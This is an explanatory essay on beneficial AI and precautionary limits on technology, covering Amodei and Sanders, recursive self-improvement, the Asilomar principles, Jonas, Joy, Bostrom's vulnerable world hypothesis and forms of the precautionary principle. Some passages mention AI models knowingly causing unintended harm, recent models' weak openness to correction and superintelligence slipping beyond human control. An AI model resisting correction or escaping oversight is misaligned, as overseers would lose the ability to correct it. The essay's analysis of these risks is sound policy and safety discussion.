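# Beneficial AI and Precautionary Limits on Technological Progress

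## What "beneficial AI" and "a limit on technology" mean

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence designed to act in human interests, including interests its designers did not write down. A limit on technology is any deliberate bound on how far or how fast a technology may advance. A limit is precautionary when people set it before they know the full danger, because they think a serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved it. Many people want AI to be both beneficial and limited, and in the autumn of 2026 American politicians and companies were arguing over whether it could be both.

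Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, predicted in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he claimed that AI can be built safely and promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would permanently ban the most powerful kind of AI and create a cabinet department to regulate the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders accepts that AI is valuable for research and health care and that the experts' fears may prove misplaced, but he wants Congress to act on their warnings now, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

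Amodei and Sanders agree that AI should help people, and Amodei also wants some kind of limit. Defining a few terms will help clarify where they disagree.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached, so a model drops off the frontier when others overtake it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train a model. Compute is convenient to regulate because a developer can work it out before training starts, whereas it can measure what a model can do only once the model exists. Compute is a poorer guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations.

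Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* distinguishes this sense from President Trump's use of the word for AI in general. The Sanders bill sets a lower threshold. According to TechRadar, it covers AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or that could threaten humanity. A law against "superintelligence" could therefore cover quite different systems depending on how its drafters define the word.

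Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the full form as a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, but parts of the cycle were already running. Its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In one experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each attempt closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed roughly 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours,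 using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, the experiment shows why the prospect alarms some people and encourages others, since the same automation could speed up safety research along with everything else.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. The second part matters for AI because people might survive comfortably but permanently lose the power to decide their own affairs. Estimates of the risk from AI are personal judgments. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, as Common Dreams reported.

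### Beneficial to whom?

The best-known statement of the goal is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute drew them up with participants at a conference called Beneficial AI, and the list has since collected 5,720 signatures. The first principle is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", but it does not define "beneficial". For *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) asked several experts about the wording. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, objected that "beneficial" means different things to different people and that one can rarely benefit everybody. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, liked the word because it forces people to ask who benefits.

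"Beneficial AI" can mean at least three things, and the Asilomar list has traces of each. It can mean AI that serves the people who use it, AI that is good for humanity as a whole, or AI whose benefits reach people broadly.

In the narrowest sense, beneficial AI serves its user. An AI is aligned when it pursues what the people it serves want. Designs for achieving this vary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, would keep the machine uncertain about human preferences so that it goes on learning them. But the people an AI serves may want different things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. It calls it misuse when the user asks for the harm. An AI that helps a hacker attack a power grid is aligned with its user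 but harms other people.

Developers have begun to aim for more than satisfying the user's wishes. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues that aligned behavior should also respect long-term concerns and effects on other people. The team listed fifteen traits, including honesty, caution about risk and respect for human agency, and had a language model generate conversations that put those traits under strain. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good responses. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests than a model given the same amount of training without the conversations, and significantly worse on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. So a model can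 be trained to be "beneficial" to some degree, though one company chose the traits. The team also found that recent models remained relatively weak on corrigibility, meaning openness to human correction, which matters a good deal if people are to impose limits on AI later.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI should actively support human and ecological flourishing. It argues that preventing harm would not by itself make AI good for people, just as psychologists could not learn what a good life is from instruments for diagnosing illness.

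What is good for humanity as a whole is harder to define. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity has no single, consistent set of goals for an AI to adopt, citing arms races, trade disputes and environmental damage as cases where people pursue interests that hurt others. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to give a machine one goal on behalf of everybody, but it is less serious for a more modest version of the idea. People who disagree about almost everything can still agree that they do not want to go extinct, and an AI that avoids outcomes of that kind is better for humanity than one that does not.

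*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that witnesses largely treated AI's benefits as a universal good, without asking whether a small group might receive most of them. Hopes for these benefits, often ones that did not yet exist, such as a cure for cancer, also made the risks seem worth taking.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the benefits of technology belong to everyone. They begin with two inventions that both worked but were not equally available. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business. Doctors generally adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon,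 Jan Palfijn, published a similar device in the 1720s. In 1959 Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt at Volvo, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without royalties. The belt has since saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude from this that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, and they call this the Central Claim. "Materially" means that people actually receive something, not just a theoretical chance to benefit. They offer five arguments for the Central Claim, each of which they think has gaps that the others help to fill.

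- *Human rights.* The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in the benefits of science, and rights to health or education often depend on technology. This argument is strong but capped, because it runs out once people's basic needs are met.
- *Beneficence.* If developers can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves, they should. Critics can reply that advanced AI is enormously expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the possible gain, while conceding that some philosophers count absolute cost too.
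- *Luck of birth.* A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Sharing technology is one way to reduce that unfairness. Cash might do it as well, but rich countries are not transferring enough of it.
- *Shared knowledge.* Every invention draws on a stock of ideas that people built up over millennia. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that those who passively benefit from a public good owe anything for it. AI developers are hardly passive, however, since they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.
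- *Global institutions.* Trade and property rules bind people across the world and leave many of them badly off, so those with the power to correct the injustice have some duty to do so.

None of this requires equal shares. Some people may deserve more than others for their inventions, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject the idea that inventors have a moral right to exclusive benefit.

Their claim covers only technologies that are both transformational and beneficial, and they say that AI might not qualify. It therefore doesn't show that a company must build a dangerous system for the sake of the poor. They also distinguish it from claims about controlling risk, which they think are probably sound as well. But the beneficence argument treats unrealized benefits as a real loss, so anyone who accepts it has to count the benefits lost when limits delay a technology. The arguments from shared knowledge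 and global institutions are mostly about how to divide what technology yields, and they give much less reason to hurry.

### Kinds of limit

Limits differ first in what they cover. The broadest would limit technology in general, and slightly narrower ones would limit all AI. The moratorium on new AI data centers that Sanders and other lawmakers proposed earlier in 2026 comes close to a limit on all AI, because many kinds of AI run in those data centers. Other limits apply only to frontier models. Amodei's proposed rules, as summarized in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would exempt smaller companies. The narrowest limits cover a single capability. Asilomar principle 22, for instance, would place strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth.

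A narrow limit on AI may give up more benefits than it seems to, because dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from useful ones. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet found a reliable way to delete a dangerous ability from a trained model, and that attempts might also damage useful abilities. A regulator who wants to stop models from helping with biological weapons may end up restricting models that help with vaccines.

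Limits also differ in form. A ceiling restricts how capable a technology may become, however slowly it develops, just as a height limit near an airport applies however slowly a building goes up.

A speed limit limits how much a technology may advance in a given time, much as a rent cap limits yearly increases. A landlord who may raise the rent by 3% a year can eventually charge any amount, but tenants get time to adjust or move.

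A conditional limit is one that the authorities lift once someone has supplied specified safety evidence. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until its trials have satisfied the regulator. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must supply the evidence.

A ban is a prohibition with no built-in condition for lifting it. For example, airlines cannot earn an exemption from the rule against smoking on flights by installing better ventilation. Lawmakers could repeal the rule, but it does not specify when they should.

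These forms can overlap, because a ceiling or a speed limit describes what is limited, while a condition or a ban describes whether or how the limit ends. The Sanders bill combines a conditional limit with a permanent ceiling. Companies would have to suspend advanced AI work until regulators had set safety requirements, and could never build superintelligence. Campaigners' labels can also mislead. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, which is a conditional limit under the definitions above.

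### Four ways the aims could relate

A limit on technology could conflict with beneficial AI, help bring it about, become redundant once AI is beneficial, or still be needed after that. More than one of these can be true at once. For example, a limit on the speed of AI development might delay a cure for a patient who needs it this year and also give developers time to make the next model safer. The relationship may also depend on the form of the limit and on what "beneficial" means.

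A limit on AI could clearly conflict with beneficial AI for patients, who might miss out on cures. There is also a practical objection to a limit. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be both risky and difficult. The potential gains were so large, and the cost of building it was falling so fast, that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Amodei adds that a halt could let authoritarian states build superintelligence first. How sharp the conflict is depends partly on whether specialized tools can find most of the cures, which is still unknown. If they can, patients would lose little from a ban on superintelligence, but they would lose a great deal if the cures need something far more capable than today's models.

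Redundancy is the view that making AI safe makes a limit pointless. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, told Conn that only aligning superintelligence with humanity's true goals would bring significant benefits and avoid existential catastrophe. If the danger comes from bad goals, good goals should remove it. Well-built AI might also protect people from badly built AI, and Amodei expects it to be among the best tools for this. The view depends on people knowing that an AI is beneficial before they rely on it. It also requires more than alignment with the user, since a perfectly obedient AI would not protect people from a malicious owner.

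Those who see a limit as a means, such as Amodei, think that safety work needs time. Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the day. Amodei thinks they can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei still opposes a full pause and calls instead for speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. The benefit of such limits depends on how developers use the extra time, and would be very small if they used it to build the next model faster.

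The last possibility is that a limit remains necessary even if alignment works. OpenAI now holds a version of this view. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman warn that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They have not given up on building superintelligence, so their proposal falls short of a ban.

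Alignment might not be enough for a second reason, which applies even if people can understand every AI system. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, and that could not have been prevented by fixing one person's behavior or one system's alignment. They left these risks out of their technical plan, reasoning that a developer can do little about them alone and that they often call for new norms or institutions.

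## Philosophical arguments for limiting technology, and the replies

The idea that people should hold back a technology before it does serious harm is older than the dispute over AI. Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, defended it in the 1970s because of industry's effects on nature and future generations. Bill Joy, a computer engineer, applied it in 2000 to technologies that can copy themselves. In 2019 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if an invention were bound to ruin any civilization that discovered it. The three reached different conclusions about how much technology people should give up.

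### Jonas on power and foresight

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) starts from the moral rules people already had. Rules such as "love thy neighbor" concern people who live at the same time and deal with each other directly. Following them takes goodwill and ordinary judgment, but no scientific knowledge. Nobody held a well-meaning person responsible for the distant effects of an act, and nature seemed too vast for people to damage.

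Jonas thought that these rules still worked for daily life but were inadequate for modern technology, whose effects can reach the whole planet and last for generations. The effects also accumulate, often irreversibly, so each new step creates a situation nobody has faced before, and past experience is little help. He argued that people with that much power have a duty to know what it will do, but cannot fully meet this duty because their ability to predict lags behind their ability to act. He concluded that this ignorance matters morally in its own right, and that people who recognize it ought to restrain themselves.

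In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), Hans Jonas proposed that when forecasts about a technology disagree, the worse one should count for more. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) traces his reasoning. Jonas observed that people recognize what they do not want much sooner than what they want, so imagining a ruined or dehumanized future helps them discover what they value. He called this method the "heuristics of fear". Because people do not naturally fear for those not yet born, he thought that everyone had a duty to imagine such futures and to let themselves be moved. Doing so teaches them that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". On this view, a forecast of disaster can rule out an action even if the disaster is not probable, and a forecast of great benefits cannot justify the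 risk.

Jonas's argument depends heavily on the principle about gambling with humanity, which he admitted he offered without proof. Someone who rejects his philosophy of nature could still accept a weaker version, since extinction is permanent and would affect people who never agreed to the risk.

A natural objection is that Jonas's rule would forbid nearly everything. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that precautionary measures are normally provisional, and authorities adjust them as the science improves. Jonas, by contrast, thought that the uncertainty would never go away and that a merely possible catastrophe was enough reason to forbid a technology. But people can imagine a path from almost any major technology to catastrophe. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.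 A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, according to Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*. Jonas's rule would have stopped the test at those odds, or at any odds above zero.

The rule can also forbid both a choice and its opposite. A government that blocks a line of medical research might leave people defenseless against a pandemic, so a disaster is possible whether it blocks the research or allows it.

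Jonas's defenders can answer that the rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, which a new car or painkiller doesn't pose. This reply exempts most individual inventions, but it fits poorly with what Jonas feared most. He worried less about a sudden disaster such as nuclear war than about a gradual one caused by rising production, consumption and population. No single invention is responsible for that, so a rule against it would have to cover economic growth in general. He also wanted to protect the "essence" of humanity, which genetic engineering might threaten even if everyone survived. The objection therefore works against Jonas's own version of the rule. It is much weaker against a version that covers only extinction and requires some evidence for the forecast, though that version needs a decision rule to specify how much evidence is enough.

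It is also hard to tell whether a warning of doom was justified. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's reply to people who mock alarmists after things turn out well. He wrote that the point of predicting doom is to prevent it, so a good outcome does not show that the warning was foolish. This is fair, but a successful warning and a false alarm can then look the same afterwards. Since the outcome alone can't settle the question, people have to judge a warning by whether the danger it described had a real mechanism.

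Jonas's critics also accuse him of authoritarianism. He speculated that it might take a well-meaning tyranny, perhaps helped by mass deception, to make people consume less. Dinneen defends these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing freely before someone forces them to. Even on this reading, Jonas left open how a democracy would adopt his rule, as Bertrand also notes.

### Joy on self-replicating technology

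Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, insisted that he was no Luddite. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century generally required rare materials, secret information or large facilities, which kept them mostly in the hands of states. Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction.

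The new technologies could also copy themselves, so they could spread after a single accident, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy's extreme example came from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who described tiny replicators that could reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so Joy did not expect them to stop on their own.

Joy considered two ways to avoid giving anything up. People could settle other planets, but that would abandon most of humanity and might take the danger along. They could also build shields, such as the kind of artificial immune system Drexler had proposed for the natural world. Joy thought that this system could malfunction and attack what it was meant to protect, and that the research needed for any such shield would be at least as dangerous as the original threat. He concluded that the only realistic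 option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had realized that these weapons, once created, would be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. The precedent supports Joy's reasoning better than it supports the scope of his proposal, because biological weapons were a military program, and Joy conceded that the new technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. Enforcing relinquishment would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and inside companies, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would also need a code of conduct and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

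The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He accepted narrow forms of relinquishment, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that researchers should not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. But he argued that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground, to the people least likely to be careful. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that it would harm patients, asking whether anyone should tell people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were canceled because someone might misuse the technology.

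Joy did not want to end genetic engineering either. He thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. The two men differed mainly over whether limits should start at research, as Joy thought, or at building the dangerous product, as Kurzweil thought. The better choice depends on how hard it is to build the product once people have the knowledge. Making the first atomic bomb was a huge industrial effort even after physicists understood the principle, so inspectors could have looked for factories. Joy feared that self-replication might arrive suddenly. If it did, a rule against finished replicators would come too late, because anyone with the knowledge would be a short step from building one. If building the product is hard, Kurzweil's rule protects people while restricting much less research.

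The record so far gives some support to Kurzweil. In 2000, Joy thought it quite likely that nanotechnology would achieve its key breakthrough, a molecular machine able to build almost anything, within 20 years. No such machine existed by 2020, so a government that had closed the field in 2000 would have lost its benefits to avoid a danger that had not yet arrived. But Joy also thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, which is still a few years away.

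The philosopher Max More, a supporter of human enhancement, also criticized Joy's proposal, calling his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More later proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. It holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict innovation rather than on developers. They must consider the harms of a restriction, including lost opportunities, as well as its benefits.

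More's principle corrects the mistake of overlooking the harm that delay causes. Deaths from a vaccine's late arrival matter as much as deaths from a bad vaccine, but only the second kind is likely to make the news. The principle works best when people can learn from their errors, as when a company recalls a faulty product. It works badly for a technology whose first serious accident could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Extinction would also destroy every future opportunity, so anyone who consistently counts lost opportunities has a strong reason to avoid even a small chance of it.

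### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way of putting them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

He illustrates the idea with an imagined history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines instead that anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could ban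 nuclear physics, but banned students would wonder about the reason and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Eventually people would destroy many cities, and governments would try to confiscate glass and batteries by force.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or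 a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

- *Easy mass destruction (Type-1).* A technology lets individuals or small groups do enormous damage. The risk depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, civilization probably would not.
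- *Incentives to strike first (Type-2a).* Powerful states can devastate civilization and have a reason to do so. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped deter a first strike because the other side could still retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other would do so first.
- *Small harms that add up (Type-2b).* Many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world in which the climate is so sensitive that greenhouse gases warm it by 15 or 20°C.
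- *Hidden danger (Type-0).* Everyone is well coordinated and expects a technology to be beneficial, but they have missed something. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into a different form of matter. He thinks this extremely unlikely, but scientists do make such errors. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

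Bostrom then looks for a general defense. Stopping all technology would mean stopping inventive activity everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Making people less destructive would not help much. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one such person or many thousands. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning, say, four factors of ten, then halving the supply of such people covers only 0.3 of a factor of ten, or about 8% of the range.

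That leaves far stronger policing and global governance. Policing would have to stop nearly every individual who prepared an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At about $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would have to stop states from using devastating technologies and make them police their own citizens. With both in place, Bostrom thinks, people could safely continue to develop technology even if the hypothesis is true. His proposal is therefore mainly a substitute for a broad limit on technology, but it would severely restrict privacy and national independence.

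The obvious reply is that the remedy could do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. Bostrom accepts that such policing could help despots resist rebellion, and that a world government under bad leaders might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Better domestic control could also make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have relied on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and says only that the case for stronger powers grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true.

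Bostrom's definitions make the trade look worse than it might at first. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would be horrific, but the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end, and would then be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. So someone who thinks the likely black balls would fall well short of extinction has good reason to refuse the trade.

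People who dislike Bostrom's conclusion sometimes exaggerate it. One reader made this complaint in a comment on the online post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, noting that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary for a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. The reader is partly right. Bostrom does say that any general ability to handle such inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance, but he also suggests narrower measures that give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.

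Governments might prefer to wait until a black ball appears before building anything like the Panopticon. Bostrom replies that they could have only days or hours to react, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build and treaties can take decades. He suggests building the system early and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that its existence might make oppression more likely.

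A limit on a technology also needs policing, and how much depends on what people need to build it. If it takes rare materials or huge facilities, inspectors can watch those and leave everyone else alone, but they have to watch everybody if it takes only knowledge and household goods. OpenAI's leaders feared that stopping superintelligence would take global surveillance. That is more likely if powerful AI can be trained on ordinary computers than if it continues to need enormous data centers.

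### How wide must a limit be?

Even a well-enforced limit on AI might be too narrow if other technologies help AI advance. The online post *How bad would AI progress need to be for us to think ...* raises this problem for people who want to slow AI but welcome economic growth and science in general. Growth and science also help AI researchers, for example by funding them and improving their tools. So there must be some level of danger from AI at which slowing all progress would be worthwhile. The post asks why people believe the danger is below that level, but doesn't answer the question.

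Suppose a year of general progress brings dangerous AI forward by a fraction *f* of a year and has other benefits worth *B*, such as better medicine and less poverty. If getting dangerous AI a full year earlier does expected harm *D*, slowing all progress is worthwhile only if *f* × *D* is greater than *B*. If *f* is one tenth, *D* has to be more than ten times *B*. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction might well believe the harm is that large.

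But this comparison leaves out the option of limiting AI directly. If a limit on AI holds, general progress no longer brings dangerous AI closer, and people can keep the benefits of other technologies. The case for limits extends to those technologies only to the extent that the limit on AI fails. For example, a ceiling on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms become more efficient. Regulators could respond by lowering the ceiling or by controlling advanced chips as well, and both steps would be much narrower than a limit on all technology. Bostrom pictures inventions as balls in an urn, some of them connected by elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others with it. A limit should cover the inventions that are closely tied to the dangerous one.

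Another weakness of slowing all technology is that it also delays protective inventions. If all research ran at half speed, dangerous and protective inventions would arrive later but in the same order. This would help only if something other than technology, such as trust between countries or the quality of their laws, improved in the meantime. Bostrom's objection about permanent stagnation doesn't apply, because progress would continue at a slower pace. The case for a wide limit is strongest for people who think that growth itself does damage, as Jonas did, or who see growth as part of the danger from superintelligence, as the ecologist Salvador Pueyo does.

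### Delaying the dangerous and speeding up the protective

Bostrom's middle position is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. This is also a reply to Kurzweil's claim that the developments are inevitable, because the order in which technologies arrive matters even if people eventually build every one they can. A vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus can save many more lives than one that arrives afterwards.

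Bostrom thinks some choices about what to research are fairly obvious. In his view, researchers should not work on biological weapons. They should also not work on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. They should think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines, and they should work on better ways to monitor disease outbreaks and detect secret weapons programs.

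The approach assumes that people can tell dangerous technologies from protective ones in advance. As Bostrom points out, this approach makes no sense in the original urn, where the color of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore imagines that the balls have textures, which give some clue to their colors before anyone draws them. Laser enrichment gives an obvious clue of this kind, but many technologies do not. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty in 1980. People can still change a technology's course while it is new, but they do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change.

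Some technologies are also both protective and dangerous. Joy thought this was true of shields against self-replicating machines. Bostrom's Panopticon has the same problem. It needs AI to interpret the recordings, and he lists AI among the technologies that might give states a reason to strike first. Developing AI faster for surveillance could therefore bring that danger sooner. AI safety research can have a similar side effect if a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful for building the next one.

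Even when people can tell which technologies are dangerous, they may not be able to control which ones are developed. Bostrom describes many people pursuing inventions for money, glory and citations, so a careful researcher who leaves a dangerous project may delay it only until someone else takes over. Delay can give protective technologies a head start, but the benefit is temporary if destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances. In that case, Bostrom thinks that only policing and governance would be enough.

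The law professor John McGinnis applied a version of differential development to AI in 2010. He argued that countries could not verify a ban on human-level AI, because the research has many uses and is easy to hide. He proposed that governments instead help friendly AI develop faster than other kinds. This avoids having to enforce a ban, but governments would have to know which projects were likely to produce friendly AI before funding them.

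## The precautionary principle as a rule for decisions about AI

Jonas wanted people to give more weight to the worse forecast, but he didn't make clear how much evidence a forecast needs. Governments face the same problem with chemicals, drugs and power stations, and since the 1970s many have adopted some form of the precautionary principle. Some versions of the principle would barely affect AI developers, while others might stop them altogether.

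### Weak and strong forms

The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The usual example of a strong form is the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), a statement that 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators agreed on at a meeting in Wisconsin.

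| | Weak form (Rio) | Strong form (Wingspread) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay | Some causes and effects may remain unproven |
| Action | States should not postpone cost-effective measures | People should take precautions, with no mention of cost |
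| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

Suppose a company wants to train a model far more capable than any before it, and nobody can show that the model would be dangerous. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a government could not use the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, though it could still decline to act for another reason, such as cost. Under the strong form, the company would first have to make a case that the model was safe.

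According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a company that bears the burden of proof must meet some threshold of proof, not prove safety with absolute certainty, as critics sometimes assume. The burden also gives the company a reason to study the dangers of its product, whereas a company that can sell until someone else proves harm may prefer not to know about them.

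In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) draws on the legal scholar Richard Stewart's four versions of the principle, each of which would mean something different for AI.

- *Non-preclusion.* Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation. This is compatible with any limit on AI, or with none.
- *Margin of safety.* Regulators keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. For AI, this would be a ceiling set somewhat below the capability at which models are likely to become dangerous.
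- *Best available technology.* Those responsible must use the best protective methods that exist, unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk. AI companies could build what they liked if they used the best safeguards, even if the best safeguards were poor.
- *Prohibition.* Regulators forbid the activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. This is a conditional limit with a demanding condition.

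None of the four is a ban that can never be lifted. Precaution is a response to uncertainty, so people who want to ban superintelligence permanently need a further argument, such as the claim that nobody could ever show it to be safe.

### Three objections

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one against people who demand certainty before acting. In one poll from the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

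Sunstein objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, so the strong form forbids every option. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested drugs, but other patients die waiting for treatment. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water might have saved from five to more than a hundred lives a year, but officials worried that the expense would close some water companies and leave people drinking from private wells with even more arsenic.

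A limit on AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cure. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they fear new dangers more than familiar ones. So someone might worry about a machine takeover and forget the people who will die of ordinary diseases that AI could have helped cure. But people also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so they may underestimate that risk. Psychology alone therefore can't establish whether people worry about AI too much or too little.

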